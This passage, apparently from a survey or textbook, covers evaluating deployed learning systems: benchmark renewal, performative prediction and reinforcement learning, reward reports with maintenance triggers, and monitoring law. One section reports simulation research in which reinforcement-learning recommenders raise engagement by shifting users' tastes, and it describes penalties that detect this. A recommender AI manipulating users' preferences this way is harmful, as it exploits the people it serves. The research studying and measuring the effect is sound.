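For ε = 1 per cent, this is 0.11 per cent.

Further rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds follow and however the organisers weight the data and the votes, there are cases in which the error stays above ε²/8. As failures accumulate, each old group makes up a smaller share of the data. With 100 equally weighted groups, a classifier could fail on every item in one old group and still have an error of only 1 per cent. The proof does not show that such cases are typical, but in simulations on images and on sentence pairs, the error also levelled off above zero, although zero was attainable. A more complicated scheme lowers the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of data collection, in three sets of three.

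Incorrect labels make things worse, because a good model fails mostly on flawed items. Suppose 5 per cent of yes-or-no items have random labels. Any model will get about half of them wrong, or 2.5 per cent of all items. If it also fails on 1 per cent of all items through its own mistakes, 71 per cent of the failures that contributors collect will come from the randomly labelled items. Similarly, the audit of SWE-bench Verified examined problems that a strong model often failed and found that more than half were flawed.

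The theory addresses whether renewing a benchmark produces better models, but not whether the benchmark measures them accurately. A benchmark could stop improving models after three rounds and still give useful warning of new failures.

### The costs of renewal

If a policy scores 80 per cent on last year's test and its successor scores 74 per cent on this year's, the successor may be worse or the test may be harder. Scores may not be comparable even when the test items stay the same. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software that models use to work on them, so the same model could score differently before and after.

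Items chosen because one model failed them are biased against that model. If two models each fail a tenth of all items and half of their failures are shared, then on a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second 50 per cent. Kiela and colleagues reduced this bias in a later round by having contributors write items against two models with different designs. Selecting only difficult items can also remove easy but necessary cases, so that nobody notices when a new model starts to fail them. Shirali and colleagues cite studies in which training on adversarially collected data did not reliably make models more accurate or robust.

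Renewing a test set also gives whoever controls the process influence over the results. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a system for adding tasks to Dynabench in which each task's owner collects the data, chooses the metrics and configures the leaderboard. An owner could favour a product without falsifying any scores, for example by adding many items of a type that it handles well. Publishing the selection rules before collecting items, and having several competing groups contribute, would make this harder.

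### A fixed core and a renewed part

A team can get most of the benefits of fixed and evolving test sets by keeping one part of its test set fixed and renewing another. The team should keep the fixed part private, keep its answers out of training data, and use it only for a few important decisions, such as whether to release a version. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test items and marking them with distinctive strings of text, so that developers can filter them out of training data.

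The renewed part of the test set needs two separately reported scores. One comes from a fresh random sample of current situations and estimates how often the policy fails in ordinary use. The other comes from items that people or search algorithms found by looking for failures, and it shows whether particular weaknesses remain. An average of the two would depend mainly on how many difficult items the team happened to collect.

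A test set should get a new version number whenever its items, scoring or surrounding software change. Gilbert and colleagues include a changelog in the reward report to record when designers updated a system and what prompted them, and a test set can have a similar changelog. When a new version appears, the team should run at least one frozen old policy on both versions. Suppose that policy scores 60 per cent on version 1 and 52 per cent on version 2, and a new policy scores 58 per cent on version 2. The new policy is 6 points ahead on the same items, although comparing its score with the old policy's version 1 score would wrongly put it 2 points behind. With several frozen policies of different designs, the team can also check whether the new items are unusually hard for one of them.

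The core will eventually become less reliable too. If a policy's score on the core keeps rising while its lead over the frozen policies on fresh random samples stays the same, the team has probably fitted the policy to the core or leaked its items. The team should then replace the core and keep the old one only for comparison with past results.

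## How a deployed system changes what is measured

A test set or a log describes people as they were when someone collected it. With unlimited logs, full coverage and no hidden confounders, an engineer could calculate exactly how a new policy would have performed last month. The policy could still perform differently next month, because releasing it changes the conditions that the logs describe.

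Users adapt to a deployed system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it expects to default, which makes default more likely. A system also influences which data its designers collect. Gilbert and colleagues mention programs that send more police patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, where the extra patrols can then produce more arrest records. The wider domain also responds, an effect called exogenous feedback in the reward reports. In Los Gatos, California, routing programs recommended a short cut that works only while few people take it, and suburban roads became congested.

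*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the outcome is a share between 0 and 1 that changes continuously with the forecast. At a forecast of 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it cannot be higher, so at some forecast the two must be equal.

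### Drift or self-caused change

Some changes would have happened without the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital where an ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model. A triage program may itself change when patients arrive and which ones come. The paper calls the first kind "exogenous", the opposite of what the word means in a reward report. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses clearer terms, "intrinsic drift" for the first kind and "performative drift" for the second, and notes that both can occur at once.

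A comparison of data from before and after a release mixes the effect of the new system with drift that would have happened anyway. Suppose users of a video site watched 20 minutes of sport a day before the site changed its recommender and 30 minutes afterwards. If a random group that stayed on the old recommender also went up, to 26 minutes, because of a football tournament, then 6 of the 10 extra minutes are drift and the new recommender caused the other 4.

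*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of deploying a system from the effect of retraining it. Measuring the deployment effect requires a comparison group without the system, while measuring the retraining effect requires one that uses a frozen copy. Even if retraining has no effect, the system may have changed people's behaviour a great deal before it stabilised.

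Comparing random groups of users does not detect changes that reach everyone. If a recommender leads editors to write clickbait, users in both groups see the same headlines, and the comparison shows no difference. This is a form of the interference that affects A/B tests. Randomising whole regions instead of individual users helps only if each region has its own editors.

### Retraining on data that the model has caused

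Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with a distribution $D(\theta)$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an example $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it causes:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model:

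$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes of cooking videos its users will watch each day, and recommends more of them when the prediction is higher. Users watch a mean of 10 minutes without recommendations, and each predicted minute raises the mean by half a minute, so the mean is 10 + 0.5·$x$ when the model predicts $x$. The site starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains by setting the next prediction to the latest mean, which minimises the squared error on the latest data.

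| Prediction | Mean after release | Squared error on the original data | Squared error after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

The errors exclude variation between users, which is the same in every row. Repeated retraining gives predictions of 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, converging to 20, where the prediction matches the behaviour it causes. On the original data, 10 still scores best, and each later model scores worse than the one before, although it is more accurate in use.

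Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can shift, in earth mover's distance, per unit of change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change (not the discount factor), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the cooking example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If each predicted minute added 1.5 minutes instead, the predictions would go 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing until they reached the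 limit of users' available time.

There may also be no stable model. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers fill every road predicted to be clear.

The framework assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models were deployed before it. Real viewers have habits, so their response may also depend on earlier models, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that allows for this. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate how applicants adapted. Their results show how such a retraining loop can behave, but an engineer would still have to measure how strongly a particular population responds.

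### Stable does not always mean best

In the cooking example, the stable model is also the optimal one, because at 20 only the variation between users remains. This is not true in general. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ$X$, and the true probability is ½ + μ$X$ + εθ$X$. For squared error, the two solutions are

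$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. When $X$ is 1, it predicts heads with probability 75 per cent, which matches the true probability. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83 per cent, although the true probability is then 77 per cent. But its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

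Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error *learning* and *steering*. A recommender can learn what people like, or it can steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict. A lower error after release does not show which has happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also distinguishes the accuracy of a prediction from its value. A forecast that people will watch 20 minutes of cooking videos can come true even if the extra 10 minutes are not good for them.

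If the population responds weakly, the difference between stable and optimal models is small. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Stability is easier to check than optimality, since an engineer only has to retrain on current data and see whether the model changes. But the engineer can learn little from those data about what would happen under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

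### Policies that change their environment

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to policies. Deploying a policy π produces an environment $M(\pi)$ with its own rewards and its own transition probabilities. If $V(\pi;M)$ is the value of π in environment $M$, the stable policy $\pi_S$ and the optimal policy $\pi_P$ satisfy

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;M(\pi_S)),\qquad \pi_P\in\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;M(\pi))$$

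Their smallest example has one state and two actions. The policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. This could represent a music service that plays new songs (a) and old favourites (b). As the service plays more new songs, listeners tire of them and enjoy the favourites more after a break.

Suppose ε is 0.2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the service plays new songs a quarter of the time. Favourites then earn 0.55, new songs earn 0.45, and the policy is worth 5.25. An engineer who uses these logs to estimate the value of playing only favourites gets 0.55/(1 − 0.9) = 5.5. Coverage is good and the estimate is correct for the logged environment. But once the service plays only favourites, they earn just 0.5 and the policy is worth 5.0, less than the 5.25 of the policy it replaced. New songs would now earn 0.5 too, so the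 new logs give no reason to switch back and the worse policy is stable.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if rewards and transitions respond smoothly to changes in the deployed policy and the designer adds a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. Without the penalty, a tiny change in rewards could switch the best policy from one action to another. But the required penalty can be very large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight above about 197,000, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. The penalty would then largely determine the policy. A much smaller penalty may be enough in practice, but the team's experiments used a small grid world with two agents.

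Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result from small tables of states to environments described by linear functions of features. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the optimal policy instead of a stable one.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the smoothness assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when other agents react abruptly. He lets the system draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A locally stable mixture then always exists, however erratically the environment responds. Local stability means that no small change of policy would help. But Mandal also constructs a chain of states, with a reward only at the end, in which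 a mixture is locally stable and a quite different policy would do clearly better in the same environments. A team that tests only small changes to its current policy could therefore find no improvement and wrongly conclude that none exists.

### Simulated users whose tastes change

A recommender trained for long-term engagement might increase it by changing what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with simulated users whose tastes moved towards the content they expected to see. Some tastes made users choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

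The team compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a "myopic" one that maximised only immediate engagement. To detect unwanted influence, they also scored the recommended items against users' initial tastes and against the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, which the team treated as an approximation of natural change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial tastes | Scored by "natural" tastes |
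|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement, but its users came to choose items they would not have valued before. Adding the other two scores to the training objective largely prevented this. The paper describes the resulting drop in engagement as slight, although it was about 30 per cent.

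Carroll and colleagues also tried to predict these effects before deployment, using a model trained on logs from other recommenders. For the unpenalised reinforcement learning policy, the model predicted scores of 1.28 and 2.05, but the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, so the ranking was more reliable than the predicted scores, as with estimates of reward from logs.

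The experiment shows that the mechanism can work and that these scores can detect it, but not how common the mechanism is, because the team designed the simulated users so that changing their tastes would benefit the recommender. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. Real tastes also cannot be observed, and a feed of random videos is an odd standard for what is natural.

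### Field experiments

Simulations can follow a recommender's feedback loop for years. Early simulations found that the loop narrows what people see, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites recent work in which location recommendations gradually concentrate people in the same places. Such results depend on assumptions about how users behave. Field experiments involve real people but are usually short, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that even large ones have reached opposite conclusions.

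One field experiment lasted long enough for researchers to observe how a recommender responded to its own new data. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, compared with the control group. The increase persisted for several weeks after the campaign ended, within the two months that the researchers tracked users.

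The researchers argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more related content. Changes in the mix of recommended videos support this explanation. Random assignment provides convincing evidence that the campaign had an effect, but it does not isolate the role of retraining, since viewers might also have formed new habits. A third group that saw the campaign but whose responses were excluded from retraining would help separate these explanations. If the researchers are right, the campaign revealed existing tastes rather than creating new ones, so the result is evidence of a feedback loop but not of the preference change in Carroll's simulation.

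Other experiments suggest that recommendations may not change people's opinions much. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), nearly 9,000 people took part in four experiments on a site resembling YouTube. They watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose what to watch next from four recommendations, which were either balanced or mostly on the same side as the last video. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design.

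This is good evidence against a large immediate effect. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The 2023 version says that the design does not address long-term exposure or unusually susceptible groups, and that academic experiments cannot detect very small effects, which could still matter on a platform with two billion users. The result may also depend on the type of content. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, commenting on a field study from the 2024 US election campaign, says that changing people's exposure to political views often has little effect, while changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable short-term effect.

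There is field evidence that recommenders change what people watch and what data they produce, but the evidence that recommenders change what people want or believe comes mostly from simulations.

### Measuring the response

Evaluation after release needs both fresh data, collected while the new policy is running, and a group of users who are not exposed to that policy. Suppose the designers of the cooking recommender raise the prediction from 0 to 10 while general interest in cooking adds 2 minutes to everyone's viewing. Mean viewing time rises from 10 to 17 minutes. An engineer who had only these two figures would conclude that each predicted minute adds 0.7 minutes and that retraining will converge to 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33. A group kept at a prediction of 0 would show a mean of 12, so the response is actually (17 − 12)/10 = 0.5 and the true stable point is 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24.

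The comparison must also run long enough for users to adapt and for the system to retrain on their new behaviour. After the test, engineers can give both groups the same policy for several weeks. If the groups still differ, the test changed either the users or what the recommender learned about them. To help tell which, engineers can show both groups the same selection of videos, chosen without using their histories. If the groups choose differently from that selection, the users have probably changed.

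New data collected under the deployed policy still mainly show the results of its own choices. A small share of random recommendations, among options already judged safe, can reveal tastes that the system has never tested, as the sleep campaign apparently did by accident. Engineers should record which version of the policy was running when they collected each example. Otherwise a later test set will mix several populations, each shaped by a different policy, and a good score on the mixture may not hold for any of them.

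## Deciding when to evaluate again

A deployed policy's users and surroundings change, so its designers have to evaluate it again from time to time. Repeating every test every day would be too expensive, but waiting for something to go wrong could be worse. A reward report ends with a section on maintenance, in which the designers state in advance when they will re-evaluate the policy.

### Schedule, triggers and changelog

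The maintenance part has three entries. Under *reporting cadence*, the designers give the regular interval at which they return to the report and explain why they chose it. *Update triggers* are events or thresholds that prompt a new evaluation outside this schedule. Gilbert and colleagues give the examples of a metric that leaves its safe range and a demand from a group of affected people who have the right to request an audit. The *changelog* lists every update with its date, its reason and what the team has learned since the previous one.

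A simple calculation can help with the interval. Suppose reviews take place every $T$ days and cost $C$ each, faults appear at a rate of λ per day, and a fault costs $c$ for every day that nobody notices it. A fault that starts at a random time waits half an interval on average, so the daily cost is roughly

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{\lambda\, c\, T}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda c}}$$

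If a review costs $10,000, a fault appears every 200 days and each unnoticed day costs $1,000, the best interval is about 63 days. If an unnoticed day costs four times as much, the interval halves. For a new system, the fault rate $\lambda$ and the daily cost $c$ are guesses, and the formula assumes that a review finds every fault. It still supports the common practice of reviewing a system often just after release and less often once faults have become rare.

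Gilbert and colleagues think it would not be enough to publish a new model card after each update instead. A model card gives the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people, but leaves out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would have changed their minds. A company can also replace the model behind an unchanged interface, so outsiders may not know that there is a new version. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) add in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that many products combine several models that depend on one another, and a separate card for each would not explain how the whole product fails.

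Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a course unit by Nathan Lambert, one of the people who proposed reward reports, points out that in practice developers fill in model cards when they create a model and then tend not to update them. A team could add triggers and a changelog to a model card, which would make it close to a reward report, but someone has to come back to either document to keep it current.

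The sample report on BlenderBot 3 suggests that before each planned change, the designers should record in the changelog how they expect the system to behave. At the next update, they should compare this prediction with what happened. Having a written prediction makes it harder for them to claim afterward that they expected whatever result they got.

### Six versions of a traffic controller

The most detailed example of maintenance is the imagined traffic controller in Oakland, which Gilbert and colleagues based on Project Flow. It advises automated cars near the Telegraph Avenue exit on State Route 24 which lane to use and how hard to accelerate or brake. The reward is higher when average speed is close to 25 metres per second and lower when an automated car is less than a second behind another vehicle. The reward does not distinguish between types of vehicle. Caltrans, California's transport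 department, runs the controller and meets the public works departments of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. All three must be present, and Caltrans retrains the controller after each meeting.

| Version | Date | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 October 2020 | First draft | Report on a system tested only in simulation |
| 0.2 | 1 January 2021 | Deployment | Agreement on six-weekly reviews, retraining and data sharing |
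| 0.3 | 14 February 2021 | Live performance below the simulated prediction | Stretch of freeway lengthened from 500 to 800 metres, controller retrained |
| 0.4 | 1 April 2021 | Caltrans finds that the controller holds back diesel vehicles | Diesel throughput and congestion added to the oversight metrics |
| 0.5 | 15 May 2021 | Regular meeting | Officials note a marked decline in both diesel metrics and change nothing |
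| 0.6 | 12 June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel traffic | Emergency meeting, new Diesel Vehicle Taskforce |

Versions 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 each came 44 to 46 days after the one before, which fits the six-week schedule. But a trigger prompted version 0.3. Any discrepancy between an earlier report and the system's behaviour on the road is grounds for a review, and the live results showed one. The regular review was due at the same time and would probably have led to the same discussion. The new diesel metrics in version 0.4 seem to have come from the schedule alone, since no trigger covered something nobody had thought to measure. Version 0.5 was a purely scheduled update, and version 0.6 came from a trigger two weeks before the next regular meeting.

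Before lengthening the simulated road in February, the engineers considered whether the simulated human drivers behaved unrealistically. They compared the driver model's settings with 2019 traffic data and found them representative. With the longer road, the gap between simulation and reality seemed to disappear. The triggers worked well here because the engineers could see that the prediction in the earlier report had failed.

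The officials handled the diesel problem less well. In April they left the reward and the simulated environment alone because accidents and drivers' complaints had not increased. In May they had the right numbers, but these were hard to interpret. Under the oversight metrics, higher throughput is good and higher congestion is bad, and a decline in both could mean either that fewer diesel vehicles wanted to use the exit or that they were taking another route. Nobody had decided beforehand how large a decline would require action. People in Emeryville could have explained the decline, but the city was not represented at the meetings.

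The list of triggers includes collisions, near misses, security breaches, new types of vehicle, new laws, and even large staff changes in the public works departments, but it did not include complaints from residents either. The two departments called the emergency meeting in June anyway. Caltrans officials then searched the changelog and connected the complaints with the entry from April. Without that entry, they would have had to start an investigation from scratch.

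Finding the cause did not stop the effect. The taskforce was to recommend changes within two regular meetings. With meetings every six weeks, that meant early August, four months after Caltrans first noticed the effect. The report allows officials to return to an earlier version, but every earlier version also held back diesel vehicles. Only switching off the controller would have stopped the effect immediately, and the changelog has no record of anyone proposing this. A trigger should therefore come with a default action, such as suspending the policy until a review is complete.

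### Updates at major releases

The researchers who run the film website MovieLens update their sample report on it when they make a major change to the interface or the underlying software. The changelog has 13 entries between August 1997 and March 2015, with gaps of up to three years and three months. The report lists two other triggers for an update, neither with a numerical threshold: a large change in the oversight metrics (such as the number of active users) and widespread dissatisfaction on the site's discussion forum.

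Such a loose schedule is reasonable for a small, non-commercial website where a bad recommendation wastes someone's evening, but it can leave a known kind of problem unfixed for a long time. From February 2003, new users had to rate at least 15 films before they received any recommendations. This took them 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6 per cent never finished. The researchers dropped the requirement in November 2014, almost twelve years later. They could easily have set a trigger for re-evaluation based on the share of new users who gave up, though they may have had good reasons to accept losing those users, since their recommender needed the ratings.

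The MovieLens changelog also records that the site began accepting half-star ratings in February 2003, having previously accepted only whole stars. An analyst who compares prediction errors before and after that date without knowing this could mistake the change in rating scale for a change in the recommender. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the changelog afterwards from a published history of the project, so it is a good record of what changed but not of what the researchers expected at the time.

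### Making a trigger precise

In the traffic example, a "significant" shift in the oversight metrics could trigger a review, and the agencies were to agree on what counted as significant. A *cumulative-sum rule* replaces this judgment with a calculation. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s for inspecting factory output. It adds up how far a metric has been above its normal level:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-m-k)$$

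Here $x_t$ is the metric on day $t$, for example the percentage of users who complain, and $m$ is its normal level. The allowance $k$ keeps small fluctuations from adding up. The sum $S_t$ starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of good days does not offset later bad ones. The rule raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Suppose the normal complaint rate is 2 per cent, $k$ is 0.5 percentage points and $h$ is 3 points. If the rate rises to 3 per cent and stays there, each day adds 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. The sum reaches 3 on the sixth day, which does not exceed the threshold, and 3.5 on the seventh, which raises an alarm. A jump to 6 per cent would add 3.5 points and raise an alarm on the first day. A lasting rise to 2.4 per cent would never raise one if the rate were perfectly steady, because each day would subtract 0.1. Designers therefore set the allowance,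 $k$, according to which changes they consider too small to matter, and a common choice is half the rise they want to detect.

Complaint rates vary by chance from day to day, which causes false alarms. The frequency of these alarms depends mainly on the number of users. The following figures apply if each user complains independently with a probability of 2 per cent, so every alarm is false.

| Users per day | Chance variation in the daily rate (standard deviation) | Average time to a false alarm |
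|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 points | 11 days |
| 200 | 1.0 point | 115 days |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | So long that it hardly matters |

A service with 50 users a day would need a higher threshold and would have slower detection than one with thousands of users, which could lower the threshold and react within a few days.

Adding up the evidence across days detects a lasting problem sooner than looking at each day separately. With 200 users a day, an engineer could raise an alarm on any day with at least ten complaints, or 5 per cent. This rule would cause a false alarm about every 134 days, slightly less often than the cumulative sum. But after a lasting rise to 3 per cent, it would take 12 days on average to raise the alarm, compared with about a week for the cumulative sum. The single-day rule raises no alarm during a run of days with seven or eight complaints, which is what a moderate, lasting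 problem usually looks like.

A company that monitors 50 independent metrics, each with a false alarm every 115 days, would get one about every two days. Staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. The company could raise all the thresholds, but this would slow detection. It could also respond to each alarm with a quick check of the data, and run a full evaluation only if the change looks real. False alarms should be recorded in the changelog as well, because they show whether the thresholds are sensible.

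Some teams continuously recalculate the normal level, for example as the average of the past 30 days, to allow for seasons and growth. This can hide a slow rise in complaints. Suppose the complaint rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. Each day's rate is then only 0.31 points above the 30-day average, which is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the rule raises no alarm even as the rate passes 9 per cent within a year. With the normal level fixed at 2 per cent, it would raise an alarm on day 42. A team that wants to change the normal level should do it by hand and record the reason in the changelog.

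An alarm shows that the metric has changed, but not that the policy caused the change. If some users have stayed on an old policy, $x_t$ can instead be the difference in the metric between the two groups, with a normal level of zero. The effect of a news event that annoys everyone then cancels out, but so does any harm that affects both groups equally. The difference is also noisier than a single rate, particularly if the comparison group is small.

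### Late outcomes and missing metrics

Many outcomes arrive too late for a quick alarm. Suppose half of all complaints arrive on the day of the problem and the other half two weeks later, and the true rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. For the first 14 days the team receives complaints at a rate of 2.5 per cent, with 1.5 points from new cases and 1 point from cases before the rise. This equals $m+k$, so the sum stays at zero. It starts to grow on day 15, and the alarm comes on day 21 instead of day 7. A trigger based on 90-day survival, the reward in the sepsis study, would react after three months at the earliest.

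Monitoring an early sign of the outcome, such as unusually high doses, shortens the wait, but the sign may stop predicting the outcome once a policy has learned to influence the sign. The scheduled review is a good time to check whether the sign is still predictive, because the late outcomes of older decisions are known by then. Designers could also make the interval between reviews long enough for these outcomes to be known.

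Thresholds cannot catch a harm that nobody measures. In the traffic example, noise in Emeryville was not a metric, and the people who suffered from it were not users of the system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from individuals and looking for patterns among them. These reports can reveal problems the designers did not anticipate, but they are one-sided because few people report that nothing happened. A group with an interest in the result can also try to distort the pattern by sending many reports, while other people may find reporting too much trouble or not know that they can do it.

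Changes in reporting habits can therefore change a complaint rate as much as a real problem can. A new "report" button could double complaints about an unchanged policy, and people who have given up on getting an answer may stop complaining about a policy that has become worse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* also states its premise that reports should lead to action and not sit in an online database. So if complaints are used to trigger a new evaluation, somebody outside the product team should be able to see the reports and call for a review.

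Scheduled reviews are slower than triggers, but they let people ask open questions. A trigger based on a metric can only detect problems that the metric measures, whereas a city official at a review meeting can ask where the diesel vehicles went. This seems to be the main reason to use both.

### Legal duties to keep looking

Reward reports are voluntary, but some laws require similar work. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up *post-market monitoring*. They must have a written plan and actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

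Like the maintenance part of a reward report, Article 72 leaves the choice of metrics and intervals largely to the provider. Under the Act's next article, a serious incident triggers a duty to report to the authorities, usually within 15 days of the provider learning about it, and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include grave damage to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act lists safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, so a European version of the Oakland controller might fall under these rules. But more noise and slightly dirtier air in a neighbouring town would probably not count as a serious incident, and a film recommender such as MovieLens would not normally be high-risk.

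The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, the monitoring duty has little practical force for most of these systems. Providers that already sell medical devices or other regulated products must still monitor them under older laws.

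In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Since a December 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

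Suppose a program warns nurses about patients who may be developing sepsis. A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on records from additional hospitals, as long as the retrained version still detects at least 85 per cent of cases on a protected test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If it detects only 83 per cent, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. Extending the program from adults to children would probably need a new application, because that changes which patients the program is intended for.

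Such a plan specifies which changes are allowed and which tests they must pass, whereas an update trigger specifies when to look at a system again, even if nobody has changed it. A learning medical system would need both. Unlike reward reports, the plan also requires an outside authority to examine the tests and thresholds before the manufacturer uses them. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications requiring a new assessment if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Both arrangements work best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee, and neither would have helped anyone predict that a traffic controller would divert diesel vehicles into another town.

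### Who uses reward reports

There is little sign that companies have adopted reward reports. Gilbert and colleagues produced all four samples themselves, although Meta's BlenderBot team helped with one. Reward Reports' *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* announced a June 2022 workshop where participants were to try out the template. The organisers hoped to end the day with a rich set of examples and a list of improvements. The project opened a public GitHub repository where anyone can contribute a report on a well-known system. These efforts show some interest among researchers, but a company's own report on a live product, maintained over several years, would be much stronger evidence that the idea works.

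The proposal has had some influence on AI governance research. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) name reward reports as a possible starting point for tracking systems that change after release. They consider it an open question what a register of such systems should contain and how anyone could verify the entries.

One objection is that voluntary reports will be most common where they are least needed. Lambert's course unit acknowledges that many influential systems belong to private companies with little regulation, and concludes that the burden of documentation falls on the public. The project therefore invites outsiders to write reports, but they can document only what a company reveals. In the sample report on MuZero, the entry on how data move through the system reads "not well documented", and the entry on surprising engineering choices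 reads "Not documented." Outsiders cannot set a trigger on a metric they never see, though they could publish these gaps, which may put some pressure on a company.

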